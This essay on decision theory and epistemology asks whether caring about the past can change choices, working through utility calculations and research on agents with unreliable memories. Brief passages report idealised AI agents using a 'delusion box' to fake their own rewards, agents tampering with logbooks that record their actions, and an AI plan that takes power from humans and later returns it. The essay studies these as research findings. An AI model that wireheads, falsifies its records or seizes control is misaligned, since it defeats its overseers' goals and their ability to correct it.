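# Whether knowledge of the past lies wholly in the present and future, and what this means for decisions that depend on history

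## The argument over $100 earned, given or stolen

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, meaning anything that makes choices, ought to choose when it is uncertain what will follow. Epistemology is the study of knowledge and rational belief. Questions about the past belong to both fields. People commonly care about **history**, the sequence of events up to the moment of choice, as well as about how things stand at that moment. For example, they want to have money and to have got it honestly. But an agent cannot observe the past directly. It has only **records**, which are present features, such as memories, documents or fossils, that correlate with past events. It is therefore unclear whether caring about history can affect what an agent decides and, if it cannot, whether such caring matters.

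A brief argument that it makes no difference whether $100 was earned, given or stolen appears in the comments under *The VNM independence axiom ignores the value of information*, a post by kilobug on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and decision-making. The post is about whether a rational agent may pay extra for certainty. The commenters began discussing the past through that question and took most of their terms from it.

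### Why the dispute arose over the independence axiom

In expected utility theory, an **outcome** is a complete description of what happens. "Dana has $100" is not an outcome in this sense because it doesn't specify how she got the money. A **utility** is a number representing how strongly an agent prefers an outcome. Dana, for example, assigns 10 to $100 she earned, 8 to $100 she was given, and 2 to $100 she stole. The zero point and unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale, and only the relative size of the gaps affects her choices. A lottery assigns a probability to each of several outcomes, and its **expected utility** is the average of their utilities, weighted by those probabilities. An even chance of earned or stolen money has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6, which is less than 8, so Dana would rather have the gift.

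John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the "VNM" of the post's title, proved that an agent whose preferences among lotteries obey a few axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. One of these axioms is independence. *Geometric Rationality is not VNM Rational*, a forum post that rejects the axiom, gives its exact form. For any lotteries A, B and C and any probability p (below 1):

A ⪯ B if and only if pC + (1 − p)A ⪯ pC + (1 − p)B

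where "⪯" means that the agent likes the second lottery at least as much as the first. In ordinary words, mixing the same third possibility into two lotteries must not change which of them the agent prefers. An agent that maximises expected utility meets this condition automatically, since both mixtures contain the term p × u(C), which drops out of the comparison. If Dana prefers earned money to a gift, she must also prefer a coin toss between earned money and nothing to a coin toss between a gift and nothing.

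In the counterexample from kilobug's post, kilobug prefers a trip to Ecuador to a laptop, and a laptop to a trip to Iceland. Independence then implies that kilobug should prefer a coin toss between Ecuador and the laptop to one between Ecuador and Iceland. But the toss between the two trips has an advantage, because kilobug would know that a trip was coming and could ask for days off, buy a backpack and start on the passport before the result. kilobug's earlier article, *Is risk aversion really irrational ?* (2012), similarly argued that a risk puts an agent at a disadvantage until its result is known, because the agent must plan with less knowledge and work through more contingencies.

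Several commenters replied that kilobug had left relevant details out of the prizes. A trip to Ecuador with time to prepare is a different outcome from the same trip without it, and a laptop that arrives after its owner has wasted money on a passport is a different outcome from a laptop alone. Once outcomes include everything that happens to the agent, the axiom holds. kilobug objected that if an outcome includes even the agent's knowledge of what it might have got instead, no outcome ever appears in two different lotteries, so the axiom never applies. A commenter replied that this was true in principle but that the axiom could still be used as an approximation, much as people apply geometry to a desk whose edge is not perfectly straight.

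One of these replies described outcomes as "world-histories", and another commenter responded that a history is an ordered set of events, whose order can matter as well as its end point. The commenter would rather have earned $100 than received it as a gift, and would rather have received it as a gift than stolen it. The commenter still ranked theft last when the victim lost nothing overall. In that example, she thinks she has mislaid her $100, looks in an old coat pocket and finds another $100 that she would otherwise never have found. By the same reasoning, an agent might also object to having run a risk, because the risk is part of how it got where it is.

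Risk, unlike theft, depends on things that did not happen. The thread gives the example of an urn with 33 yellow balls and 1 red one. A bet on "red or yellow" pays $24,000 for certain, while a bet on "yellow" pays $27,000 in 33 cases out of 34. Adding 66 green balls, which pay nothing on either bet, lowers the chances of winning to 34 in 100 and 33 in 100. Both chances shrink by the same factor, so an agent that obeys independence keeps whichever preference it had. An agent that dislikes risk as such might switch, taking the certain $24,000 from the small urn but trying for $27,000 from the large one, where both bets are risky. This pattern of choices is known as the Allais paradox. The green balls make "red or yellow" a risky bet even when the ball drawn is red. Whether Dana stole her money depends on what she did, so a preference for honest money obeys independence, but a preference against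 having run risks can violate it.

One participant proposed a more general rule that, in this framework, outcomes cannot include an agent's own state of knowledge, its way of deciding, or events in histories that never came about. The participant who gave the $100 example thought this too restrictive, since an agent can presumably count its loved ones' states of mind among outcomes and so should be able to count its own. The first participant allowed that some inner states might be admissible, but warned that if agents can have preferences over all their decisions, no theorem about rationality is left. The independence axiom itself is also disputed. *On The Independence Axiom* argues that an agent can drop it without becoming irrational or open to exploitation. The preference for honest money is permissible with or without the axiom.

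### From the stolen $100 to a general argument

A sceptic in the same thread doubted that the preference was about history. In the sceptic's view, the person who gave the $100 example likes remembering honest work, dislikes remembering a theft and wants other people's memories to agree, all of which are facts about the present. To illustrate a real concern with history, the sceptic described an agent who lives through the theft inside a simulation, which someone then rearranges into exactly the state that honest work would have produced. Nobody can tell the difference afterwards. An agent that still thought this worse than honest work from the start would care about history. The sceptic was unsure whether the case makes sense, because the person after the rearrangement might not be the person who was there before it.

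The person who proposed the $100 example answered that people with simple theories of the good life often doubt the self-knowledge of people with more complex ones. The sceptic then withdrew the diagnosis as badly put and claimed instead that agents that care about history act exactly like some agents that don't. The sceptic argued that "there is no access to the past" and that whatever an agent knows about the past lies in its present or future, so its decisions must depend on those alone. The sceptic then asked whether an agent that cares about history is worth discussing at all, except perhaps in cases of time travel.

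The $100 example's author replied briefly that this shows only that an agent can be fooled. If the trick is good enough, the victim will act just as a successful person would, but will still not have got what they wanted. This reply may concede too much, because it disputes only the importance of the behavioural claim and not its truth.

### Credence, evidence and states

A **credence** is a degree of belief, from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Suppose Dana finds $100 in an old tin and cannot remember how it got there. She has a credence of 0.7 that she earned it, 0.2 that someone gave it to her and 0.1 that she stole it.

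**Evidence** is whatever she learns that bears on the matter. Under the money she finds an empty pay envelope. She thinks the probability of finding one there is 0.9 if she earned the money and 0.1 otherwise. She updates by conditionalization, the rule that new credences equal the old ones conditional on what the agent has learned. She multiplies each credence by the probability of finding the envelope in that case, which gives 0.63 for earned, 0.02 for given and 0.01 for stolen, and then divides each by their sum, 0.66. Her credence that she earned the money rises to about 0.95, and her credence that she stole it falls to about 0.015. She has learned something about the past from an envelope that is in the tin now, without any contact with the past itself.

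A **state** is how things are at one moment. Two worlds can be identical at noon today, with the same tin, the same envelope and the same puzzled Dana, but have different histories. In one world she worked for the money, while in the other she took it and later got the envelope some other way.

The last term describes how states and histories bear on choices. A **screens off** B from C when, once A is known, B gives no further information about C. Let A be Dana's complete state of mind at noon, B the true history of the money, and C her decision to keep it or give it away. An observer who knew nothing about Dana's state of mind could learn something about her decision from the history, since thieves and honest workers tend to end up with different memories. But for an observer who already knew her state of mind in full, the history would add nothing:

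P(decision | state of mind and history) = P(decision | state of mind)

That is true of her decision but may not be true of much else. The same observer would still learn something from the money's history about whether a neighbour is $100 short.

### Four claims and the steps between them

The sceptic's few sentences run together four claims, and a person can accept some of them and refuse others.

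- **Containment claim:** an agent's present holds, or its future will bring, everything that the agent can know of its past.
- **Dependence claim:** the agent's decisions can therefore vary only with its present state and with what that state leads it to expect.
- **Equivalence claim:** every agent that cares about history makes the same choices as some agent that does not.
- **Idleness claim:** caring about history therefore makes no difference worth discussing.

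The containment claim is about knowledge, so it does not by itself establish the dependence claim, which is about decisions. History can shape a decision even when the agent knows nothing of it. Dana, for example, may be uneasy around money that might belong to someone else because of a childhood event she has forgotten. The dependence claim still holds, because her unease is part of her present state, but it relies on the further premise that the past affects a choice only through the agent's state at the time. This premise is hard to deny in a world without time travel. But it concerns what can move an agent, and a person may accept it and still ask whether Dana's present beliefs are rational, given how she came to have them.

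If Dana's choices vary only with her present state and her expectations, the next step is to look for a utility function over the present and future alone that yields the same choices. Such a function is a **restated utility**. The natural way to build one is to replace the value of each history with the average value of all the histories consistent with her present state, weighted by her credences. Before she finds the envelope, keeping the money is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.8 to her. An agent with no interest in history that assigned 8.8 to having $100 in a tin, along with exactly Dana's memories, would keep or give up the money whenever she would. Proving that such a function always exists takes more care, especially where a choice can alter the agent's own memories.

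The equivalence claim is about *some* agent, so it does not imply that Dana herself cares only about the present, which was the diagnosis the sceptic withdrew. To get the number 8.8, whoever builds the restated utility must first ask Dana how much she minds each possible history.

The step from equivalence to idleness assumes that a difference between two agents is worth discussing only if it shows in their choices. That is a reasonable working rule for predicting behaviour, but the reply about being fooled has force against it as a general assumption. Suppose Dana and her historically indifferent double each receive $100 that is in fact stolen, along with a tin that suggests honest work. They act alike, but if Dana knew the truth, she would say that she had not got what she wanted, while her double has lost nothing it cares about. Two agents can therefore make all the same choices and still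 differ in whether the world is as they want it to be. Anyone who thinks that preferences are about the world, and not only about the agent's picture of it, has reason to accept the equivalence without concluding that Dana's preference is idle.

### What "present" and "future" cover

The sceptic shifts between two senses of "present". The early diagnosis referred to the current state of the world, including other people's memories. In the general argument, the sceptic locates the information first in the agent's "present self" and, a sentence later, simply in the present or the future. The two senses differ whenever there is a record that the agent has not seen. Dana's own state at noon consists of her beliefs, memories and habits, while the world's state also includes the unopened tin, the neighbour's recollection of some missing money and perhaps a fingerprint on the neighbour's drawer.

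The containment claim is easier to believe in the sense that covers the whole world, because unread records exist there, although how much of the past such traces preserve is a separate question. The dependence claim is convincing when it concerns Dana's own state, because a fingerprint she has never heard of cannot influence her. An argument that moves from the world to the agent's mind therefore needs the premise that a record affects a choice only once it has reached the chooser. The choice of sense also matters for the restated utility. If utility is a function of Dana's mind alone, it has to rank a convincing false memory of honest work equal to a true one. A function of the whole world's present can rank them differently, because the neighbour may still remember.

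The sceptic wrote that decisions must be conditional on the present and future. This is right in the sense that agents choose for the sake of what will happen, but evidence that has not yet arrived cannot guide a choice. Suppose a letter will come tomorrow and settle whether the $100 was stolen. Today, Dana can act only on her forecast of the letter's contents and her plan for each possible answer, both of which are part of her state today.

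The letter can still be worth waiting for because of the value of information, kilobug's subject. On a new utility scale, suppose spending the money is worth 10 to Dana if it is rightfully hers and −50 if she stole it, and leaving it in the tin is worth 0. Spending it now has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, given her original credence of 0.1 in the theft. Waiting, and spending it only if the letter clears her, has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the delay lowers her utility by less than 5. She has all these numbers today, and if the letter later says that she is a thief, that cannot alter today's decision. This is why the dependence claim refers to what an agent's present state leads it to expect, and not to the future itself.

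Different cases challenge each of these claims. Fading traces and time travel test the containment claim. Planted memories and a driver who cannot tell which exit he has reached test the dependence claim. An erasable memory of theft and a coin toss or rescue that is already over test the equivalence claim. A deception that lasts until death tests the idleness claim.

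## A thief who can erase the memory of the theft

According to the equivalence claim, every agent that cares about history makes the same choices as some agent that does not. An obvious candidate for the second agent, and the sceptic's first suggestion, is one that cares about memories instead. A drug that erases memories shows why this candidate fails.

Suppose Dana can either earn $100 or steal it. She can also buy a pill that replaces all memory of a theft with an ordinary memory of being paid. On a new utility scale, the money adds 100 for her, the effort of earning it subtracts 30, and the pill subtracts 5. Theft subtracts 200 because she minds the deed itself, whether or not she remembers it. Her friend Colin has the same numbers, but he minds only remembering a theft, so he can avoid the loss of 200 by taking the pill.

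| Plan | Dana (minds the deed) | Colin (minds the memory) |
|---|---|---|
| Earn the money | 100 − 30 = 70 | 100 − 30 = 70 |
| Steal and remember | 100 − 200 = −100 | 100 − 200 = −100 |
| Steal and take the pill | 100 − 5 − 200 = −105 | 100 − 5 = 95 |

Colin steals the money and takes the pill to forget the theft, while Dana goes to work. If both had already stolen the money, they would also disagree about taking the pill, because it would raise Colin from −100 to 95 but lower Dana from −100 to −105. They act alike only after both have taken it. Each then has $100 and a memory of payday, and no reason to treat the money as stolen.

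*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes artificial agents that resemble Colin. Each has access to a "delusion box", which it can program to alter its observations before they reach it. The paper considers four idealised agents with unlimited computing power. An agent that seeks reward uses the box to show itself the maximum reward at every step. If its ordinary reward would average 0.5 out of 1, it does so at the latest when its credence that the box exists passes 2/3. An agent with a goal that it recognises by its observations feeds itself the shortest series of observations that counts as success, and an agent that seeks correct predictions makes its inputs predictable. Only the agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing about the outside world from observations it has written itself. The paper gives informal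 arguments for most of these results, not full proofs. The first three agents use the box because, like Colin, they want something they can produce without changing the world beyond their inputs.

### End states and courses of events

Dana's refusal to steal does not refute the equivalence claim, because the theft is still in the future when she decides. An agent with no interest in the past can object to a theft it is about to commit. But this defence works only if "the future" means the whole course of events from now on. In the sceptic's case of the rearranged simulation, theft and honest work lead to exactly the same final state, so a utility function that depended only on that state would have to value them equally and could not reproduce Dana's preference.

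*Consequentialism and corrigibility*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, addresses a similar dispute about states and histories. It argues that an AI that accepts human correction needs some preferences that are not purely about future states. It gives the example of a plan that takes power from humans and later returns it. The plan fits the aim that humans will eventually be in control, but not the aim that they will remain in control.

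One commenter objected that states contain records. If someone writes every event in a logbook as it happens, an agent can express a preference about those events as a preference about what the book will contain much later. The post's author replied with two limiting cases. If the agent can tamper with the book, it will. If nobody can, the agent's preference is better described as one about histories, and the book is a detail of how the designers achieved it. Colin's memory is a logbook that he can alter for a price of 5. The commenter also thought the real world holds too many records for anyone to change them all consistently without being noticed. That would make Colin's plan harder, but it would not give him Dana's reason for rejecting it.

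The post's author accepts that the two kinds of preference are technically equivalent. If the laws of physics are reversible in time, a ranking of the world's exact states at some future date is also a ranking of the histories that lead to them. But a simple wish to tell the truth now would become an "unfathomably complicated" preference about the positions of atoms. The word "consequentialism" is also ambiguous between the two kinds of preference. Game theorists conventionally assign utilities to terminal histories, which are complete sequences of moves, and *Consequentialism in dynamic games* (2025) describes even this convention as a strong form of consequentialism.

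### A restated utility that gives the same choices

The equivalence claim needs an indifferent agent that matches Dana in every choice, including choices about a past that she is unsure of. A formula can supply one. Let *m* be Dana's own present state, including all her memories and beliefs. Let *h* be a possible history, and let *x* be a possible course of the world from now on, including what she does. Her utility U(h, x) depends on both history and future. The restated utility is

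V(m, x) = Σₕ P(h | m, x) · U(h, x)

This is the credence-weighted average that gave 8.8 for the money in the tin, but with a separate average for each possible future.

The proof that V leads to the same choices takes two steps. The expected utility of an act *a*, calculated from U, is

EU(a) = Σₓ Σₕ P(h, x | m, a) · U(h, x)

The probability of a history and a future together equals the probability of the future times the probability of the history given that future. Since *x* already includes the act, P(h, x | m, a) = P(x | m, a) · P(h | m, x). Substituting this gives

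EU(a) = Σₓ P(x | m, a) · Σₕ P(h | m, x) · U(h, x) = Σₓ P(x | m, a) · V(m, x)

The last expression is the expected value of V, so every act has the same expected utility under V as under U. An agent that maximises one will therefore choose as if it maximised the other. The equivalence claim holds for any agent that maximises expected utility and has definite credences about its past.

Suppose Dana has $100 and suspects that she stole it from her neighbour. Giving it back costs her 100, and restitution is worth 150 to her if the theft happened and nothing if it did not. She therefore returns the money if her credence in the theft is above 2/3. At a credence of 0.9, returning it has an expected utility of 0.9 × 150 − 100 = 35, so she gives it back. At 0.5, the expected utility is 0.5 × 150 − 100 = −25, so she keeps it.

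Suppose she could learn from a sealed letter whether she stole the money. If she did, she will give it back and gain 150 − 100 = 50. If she didn't, she will keep it and gain nothing. At a credence of 0.5, reading the letter gives her an average gain of 25, compared with 0 if she keeps the money without reading it, so the letter is worth up to 25 to her. At a credence of 0.9, it is worth only 10, because she would probably give the money back anyway.

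V assigns the following values to the four possible futures in which Dana reads the letter:

| Future | V |
|---|---|
| The letter reports a theft and she gives the money back | 50 |
| The letter reports a theft and she keeps the money | 0 |
| The letter clears her and she gives the money back | −100 |
| The letter clears her and she keeps the money | 0 |

A double with these values, and with no concern for history, would also pay up to 25 to read the letter. Oddly, though, it would like giving away $100 after reading one piece of paper and dislike doing so after reading another. The numbers make sense only because the letter is evidence about a theft. If Dana found out that the letter's author had tossed a coin to decide what to write, both the 50 and the −100 would become −25. Working out this change requires asking how probable the theft is after that discovery. Dana's beliefs about history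 therefore enter V as weights, even though V has no separate term for history.

Suppose that learning of a theft is as bad for Colin as remembering one, and that he has no interest in restitution. Reading the letter then makes him worse off by 0.5 × 200 = 100 on average, so he would pay up to 100 to have it burned. This looks like an exception to I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Wheeler reports the traditional defence, that apparent exceptions involve a hidden drawback to learning. Colin's dislike of knowing is one such drawback. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, argues that Good's general conclusion is false and examines the proof's assumptions. The theorem applies straightforwardly to Dana, because reading the letter changes nothing she cares about except her decision.

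### How the restated utility handles the pill

The restated utility must also give the right answer when an act alters the agent's memory. Suppose Dana has just stolen the money and remembers doing so. Her present state makes the theft certain, so V assigns −105 to the future with the pill and −100 to the future without it. Her double therefore refuses the pill, as Dana does.

An agent that tried to maximise its *later* estimate of its own success would take the pill. After the theft, its estimate is −100. After the pill, it would believe it had earned the money, and its estimate would be 70. The agent would expect to gain 170 from an act that makes things worse by 5. V avoids this mistake only if the double judges the whole future from its state at the moment of choice, before the pill takes effect.

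Commenters raised the same problem under *Utility versus Reward function*, a forum post comparing two ways of giving an agent goals. One described a better world that could be reached only by a terrible act, such as killing everyone and replacing them with happier people, and feared that an agent with a utility function over worlds would do this and erase its memory. Someone replied that erasing the memory helps only an agent that wants to believe its utility is high, and that such an agent is beyond repair anyway. The first commenter then asked what, apart from the agent's memory, could distinguish a world that began well from one made good by killing. The answer was that utility can depend on the entire history of states, whether or not the agent remembers it.

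Dana and her double make the same choices at every moment, but only the double's values change over time. Dana's U stays the same throughout her life, and only her credences change. The double's V assigns a new value to the same future whenever its present state changes.

### How much of the past the present state must carry

Researchers on automated planning routinely use a similar construction. Kaelbling and colleagues (1998) describe agents that cannot observe the state of the world directly and must infer it from their past actions and observations. Such an agent keeps a belief state, which assigns a probability to each state the world might be in. In one example, an agent is in a row of four squares, where one is the goal and the other three look the same. It begins with a credence of 1/3 in each of those three. After two attempts to move east without finding the goal, its credences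 are 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. These numbers replace the record of its moves. If the agent has calculated them correctly, they screen off its past actions and observations from the state of the world.

The agent's reward for each belief state is then the average reward of the possible world states, weighted by their probabilities. Kaelbling and colleagues concede that such an agent "appears to be rewarded for merely believing that it is in good states". But they explain that because the beliefs come from a correct model of the world, the reward on beliefs equals the agent's true expected reward. Likewise, V does not make Dana want pleasant beliefs, provided that her credences depend on evidence and not on her wishes.

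Kaelbling's agent only needs to know where it is now, but an agent that cares how it got there also needs information about its past. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) examines decision problems in which the reward at each stage depends on the whole sequence of states so far. If the four-square agent earned its reward only for reaching the goal after visiting the westernmost square, it would need a credence that it had made the visit as well as credences about its current location.

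A designer can add that information to the present state so that the agent can again plan one step at a time. Adding the entire history would always work, but the history grows with every step. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) therefore looks for the smallest addition to the physical state that still allows step-by-step evaluation. With this addition, an agent can forget most of its past without changing its choices. The designer must first know which parts of the past the agent cares about, because they determine what the addition has to include.

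### Whether the same method removes the future

The sceptic moves from the equivalence claim to the idleness claim, that caring about history makes no difference worth discussing. But the method that removed history from Dana's utility also works on the future. For each act, take the average of V over the futures that might follow:

W(m, a) = Σₓ P(x | m, a) · V(m, x)

The utility function W depends only on Dana's present state and her act. When her credence in the theft is 0.9, W assigns 35 to giving the money back and 0 to keeping it. When her credence is 0.5, W assigns −25 to giving it back. An agent with this utility function would make the same choices as Dana but care about nothing that happens after them. If Dana's concern for history is redundant because an agent without it would make the same choices, then her concern for the future is redundant too. Hardly anyone would accept that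 conclusion about a person who saves for old age, so the argument appears to prove too much.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, has questioned what theorems about expected utility imply for advanced AI, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. A creature that merely twitches, for instance, maximises a function that gives 1 to whatever it actually does and 0 to everything else. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* discusses this observation. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between the theorems and the pursuit of goals. Either way, finding a utility function that fits an agent's choices does not establish what the agent is trying to achieve.

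*Consequentialism and corrigibility* cites the example of a customer who pays a cent to swap pineapple pizza for mushroom, then another cent to swap it back, and continues indefinitely. The customer is wasting money if they care only about which pizza they end up with, but they may be getting exactly what they want if they care about the history of swaps. An observer therefore has to decide what the customer's preferences are about before calling the behaviour a mistake.

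The sceptic's best reply is that preferences are just patterns of choice. On this view, Dana's preference for honest money is just what she would choose in each situation she might face. U, V and W describe the same pattern, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures, and no further fact makes one of them really hers. Removing the future is then no longer absurd, because it changes only how her preferences are described.

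This reply is consistent and answers the charge of proving too much, but it also undermines the idleness claim. If U, V and W are equally correct, there is no reason to prefer a description that leaves out history but keeps the future. People would have to choose among them on grounds such as simplicity, and U is the simplest. It needs values for only four combinations (theft or no theft, giving back or keeping), which Dana can combine with her credences to evaluate her options after finding any letter, rumour or fingerprint. V needs new values whenever the evidence changes, and the practical way to calculate them is to start from U.

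*Consequentialism and corrigibility* takes the opposing view, that preferences are "an ingredient in the algorithm" by which an agent makes plans and not something to infer from its behaviour. The post's comments give the example of Sally, who wants to save the rainforest and would firmly refuse a machine that made her believe she had saved it. Her refusal is a choice, so people who identify preferences with choices can account for it too. But they leave out that Sally thinks about the rainforest when she makes her plans, just as Dana thinks about the theft. If such facts about deliberation matter, two agents can make the same choices and have different preferences. The idleness claim therefore fails on this view as well.

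### When the past cancels

The sceptic can still point to a real difference between past and future. Dana's acts affect what will happen, but they cannot affect what has already happened. Under certain conditions, this does make her concern for history irrelevant to her choices. Suppose her utility is a sum of two parts, one for the past and one for the future:

U(h, x) = f(h) + g(x)

The expected utility of an act is then

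EU(a) = Σₕ P(h | m, a) · f(h) + Σₓ P(x | m, a) · g(x)

If her acts neither affect the past nor give her any evidence about it, P(h | m, a) is the same for every act. The first sum then adds the same amount to every option, so it does not affect her choice. Suppose Dana assigns a value of −200 to having committed a theft but sees no value in restitution. With a credence of 0.9 in the theft, her regret contributes −180 whether she gives the money back or keeps it, so she keeps it, just as she would if she had no regrets.

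*Utility versus Reward function* proves a related result for an agent that receives rewards over a known, finite number of steps. Its total utility is the sum of all its rewards, including those it has already received. At any point, this total differs from the rewards still to come by an amount that depends only on the past. An agent that maximises the total therefore acts the same way as one that maximises only future rewards. The agent can leave past rewards out of the calculation, but it may still need to consider earlier events because later rewards can depend on them. The proof assumes that the agent calculates every probability exactly. If the number of steps has no limit, some utility functions have no matching reward function.

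Restitution does not fit the additive form. Giving the money back is better than keeping it by 50 if Dana stole it, but worse by 100 if she did not. If value were the sum of one part for the past and another for the future, the gap would be the same in both cases. A concern for history can therefore affect choices only if it makes an agent's preferences between possible futures depend on what has happened. Debts, promises and gratitude usually do this, but regret alone need not.

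*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) identifies a weaker condition, under which the past can change how much is at stake but not what is better. It gives five axioms that hold exactly when the utility of a step *t* followed by a further history *h* has the form

u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

Here r(t) is the reward for the step, and γ(t) is a weight between 0 and 1 that can depend on the step. An earlier event can make everything after it matter less, but it cannot reverse a preference about what follows, because the weight is never negative. A theft reverses Dana's preference between giving back $100 and keeping it, so her utility can take this form only if returning stolen money and giving away money she got honestly count as different steps. The present state must then include the fact that the money was stolen.

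The past can also fail to cancel when an act is evidence about it. Suppose Dana's utility is additive, and people who have stolen money are more likely than others to give $100 to charity. She estimates that the probability of a past theft is 0.6 if she gives and 0.4 if she does not. With a regret of 200, the past part of her utility is −120 if she gives and −80 if she does not, which counts 40 points against giving. This calculation follows evidential decision theory, which judges an act partly by what it indicates. Causal decision theory instead uses the same probability of theft for both acts, because giving to charity cannot affect whether she stole. The restated utility exists under either theory, as long as its weights come from that theory's probabilities.

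In Dana's case, full self-knowledge would remove the disagreement. Her complete state of mind screens off her history from her decision, and screening off works in both directions, so it also screens off her decision from her history:

P(h | m, a) = P(h | m)

So if Dana knew her own state of mind completely, giving to charity would teach her nothing about a past theft. The calculation with 0.6 and 0.4 requires her to learn something about herself by watching what she does.

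### Agents whose memories others can rewrite

The restated utility relies on P(h | m, x), the credence in each possible history that an agent's present state supports. Dana bought her own pill, but someone else might alter her memory without her knowledge. Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), studied this possibility for idealised agents with unlimited computing power. At each step, the environment gives the agent a record of everything it has supposedly done and observed. The agent uses this record, which may be false, to calculate its utility and choose its next act.

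Such an agent can prove that someone has altered a record if the record contains an act that the agent would not have chosen after the observations listed before it. Dana could reason the same way if she found a memory of taking a job that she would never have accepted. But Orseau and Ring also prove that the number of undetected changes can grow in proportion to the agent's lifetime. In their construction, the environment lets the record grow without tampering for a while, then deletes the latest part and changes the last remaining observation. The agent would have chosen every act still in the record, so it detects nothing, and the environment can repeat this forever.

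An agent with a reliable clock could detect missing time because its record would be too short. But Orseau and Ring argue that even then, an agent that seeks reward or correct predictions can be fooled an unlimited number of times in some environments. Its behaviour eventually becomes predictable, so a forger can write a record of the right length that contains exactly the acts it would have chosen. An agent that seeks knowledge is harder to deceive. It keeps acting in ways that a forger cannot predict, so only a finite number of changes can escape its notice. Orseau and Ring give arguments for these results, not complete proofs, so the results are less secure than the theorem about undetected changes. They also note that a forger might still fool the knowledge seeker by transforming a genuine record according to some rule, without predicting its acts.

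Altered memory can also make random behaviour better than any fixed rule. Orseau and Ring describe an environment that returns the agent to the same memory after each of its first two acts. From the third act onwards, it rewards the agent only for acting differently from its second act. An agent that follows a fixed rule always does the same thing when it has the same memory, so it never gets the reward. With two acts available, an agent that tosses a coin gets it about half the time. This supports the dependence claim, since past failures can't change what an agent does if its present state holds no trace of them.

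An agent that knows its memory may be false also faces a circular problem. To choose well, it must estimate what it will do later. But its later self will not know which earlier state it came from, so it will have to consider every past that could have produced its memory, including the choice the agent is making now. Orseau and Ring avoid this circularity by considering every sequence of acts the agent might have performed. They judge how probable a memory is by adding up the ways different environments could have produced it, giving more weight to simpler environments and earlier times. They favor earlier times because equal weights over infinitely many moments would not add up to a finite total. They conclude that there may be no single correct way to assign these probabilities.

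That conclusion does not undermine the equivalence claim, because Dana and her double need the same probabilities to decide. But it does affect what they should do. Given the same memories and values, Dana should return the $100 if those memories support a credence of 0.9 in the theft, and keep it if they support only 0.5.

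## How much of the past later traces preserve

How confident Dana can be that she stole the $100 depends on the traces the theft left. The containment claim, that everything an agent can know of its past is in its present or will reach it in its future, does not specify how much of the past an agent can know. It would be true whether the world contained traces of every past event or of none.

*The arrow of time and the nature of spacetime* (2013) distinguishes two kinds of record. Passive records, such as fossils, rock strata and the abundances of the chemical elements, are remnants that nobody made for a purpose, and people need a theory of how they formed to learn from them. Memory records, such as a person's recollections, are selective and indexed so that someone can find the information again. Both kinds last only as long as the physical arrangement that holds them stays stable.

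### Determinism and lost information

In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and every position in the universe at one moment and could calculate the entire past and future from them. Sober and Steel (2013), in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes*, point out that determinism alone would not make this possible. In a deterministic world, each state leads to only one later state, but two different states may lead to the same one. Suppose a clerk replaces every "paid" or "forgiven" in a register of debts with "settled". The clerk's rule is deterministic, but nobody who later reads "settled" can tell from the entry which word it replaced. In a deterministic world, perfect knowledge of the present would reveal the whole past only if different earlier states always led to different later ones.

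In classical mechanics, a complete description of the present is enough, in principle, to calculate the past. Hartle's 1997 lecture *Quantum Pasts and the Utility of History* explains why this seldom helps in practice. Astronomers can calculate where the planets used to be from their present positions and velocities. But most everyday processes involve friction, chaos or random disturbances, so tiny errors about the present can become large errors about the past.

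Determinism is not necessary either, if people want evidence rather than certainty. Sober and Steel describe a system that is always in one of two states, 0 or 1. If it was in state 0 in the past, it is in state 0 now with probability 0.96. If it was in state 1, it is in state 1 now with probability 0.98. The probability of observing state 0 now is therefore 0.96 if the past state was 0 and 0.02 if it was 1, so this observation gives a likelihood ratio of 0.96/0.02 = 48 in favour of a past 0. Sober and Steel adopt the statistician Richard Royall's convention that a ratio of 8 separates strong evidence from weak.

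The ratio measures how much the observation should change an observer's credence, but the final credence also depends on the initial one. An observer who began with a credence of 0.01 that the past state was 0 would raise it to only about 0.33 after the observation, even though the evidence is strong.

### How fast a copied record decays

A likelihood ratio describes one observation. To describe how much the present reveals about the past on average, Sober and Steel use **mutual information**:

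I(X; Y) = Σₓ Σᵧ p(x, y) · log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is the probability that X has the value x and Y has the value y, while p(x) and p(y) are the separate probabilities of those values. The result is zero if X and Y are independent and positive otherwise. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, the amount someone learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally probable.

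Suppose a clerk copies an entry, either "paid" or "unpaid", into a new register every year and burns the old one. The clerk writes the wrong word with probability 0.02. If both words were equally probable at the start, then after one year the two matching pairs of original and copy have probability 0.49 each, and the two mismatched pairs 0.01 each. The mutual information between original and copy is therefore 0.98 × log₂(0.49/0.25) + 0.02 × log₂(0.01/0.25), or about 0.86 bit. After *n* copies, the entry matches the original with probability (1 + 0.96ⁿ)/2, which includes cases where a second mistake corrects the first.

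| Number of copies | Probability that the entry is right | Likelihood ratio | Information left (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 49 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 5.0 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 1.3 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.508 | 1.03 | 0.0002 |

From the seventh copy on, the entry no longer counts as strong evidence by Royall's convention. After a hundred copies, someone who reads "unpaid" knows hardly more about the debt than someone who has not seen the register.

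The register is an instance of the Markov chain convergence theorem, which Sober and Steel state for any system with a finite number of states that meets four conditions:

- The probabilities of moving from one state to another stay constant.
- The system can get from any state to any other, though perhaps not in one step.
- The system does not run in a fixed cycle. It is enough that it might always stay as it is for one more step.
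- The state at any time screens off everything earlier from everything later.
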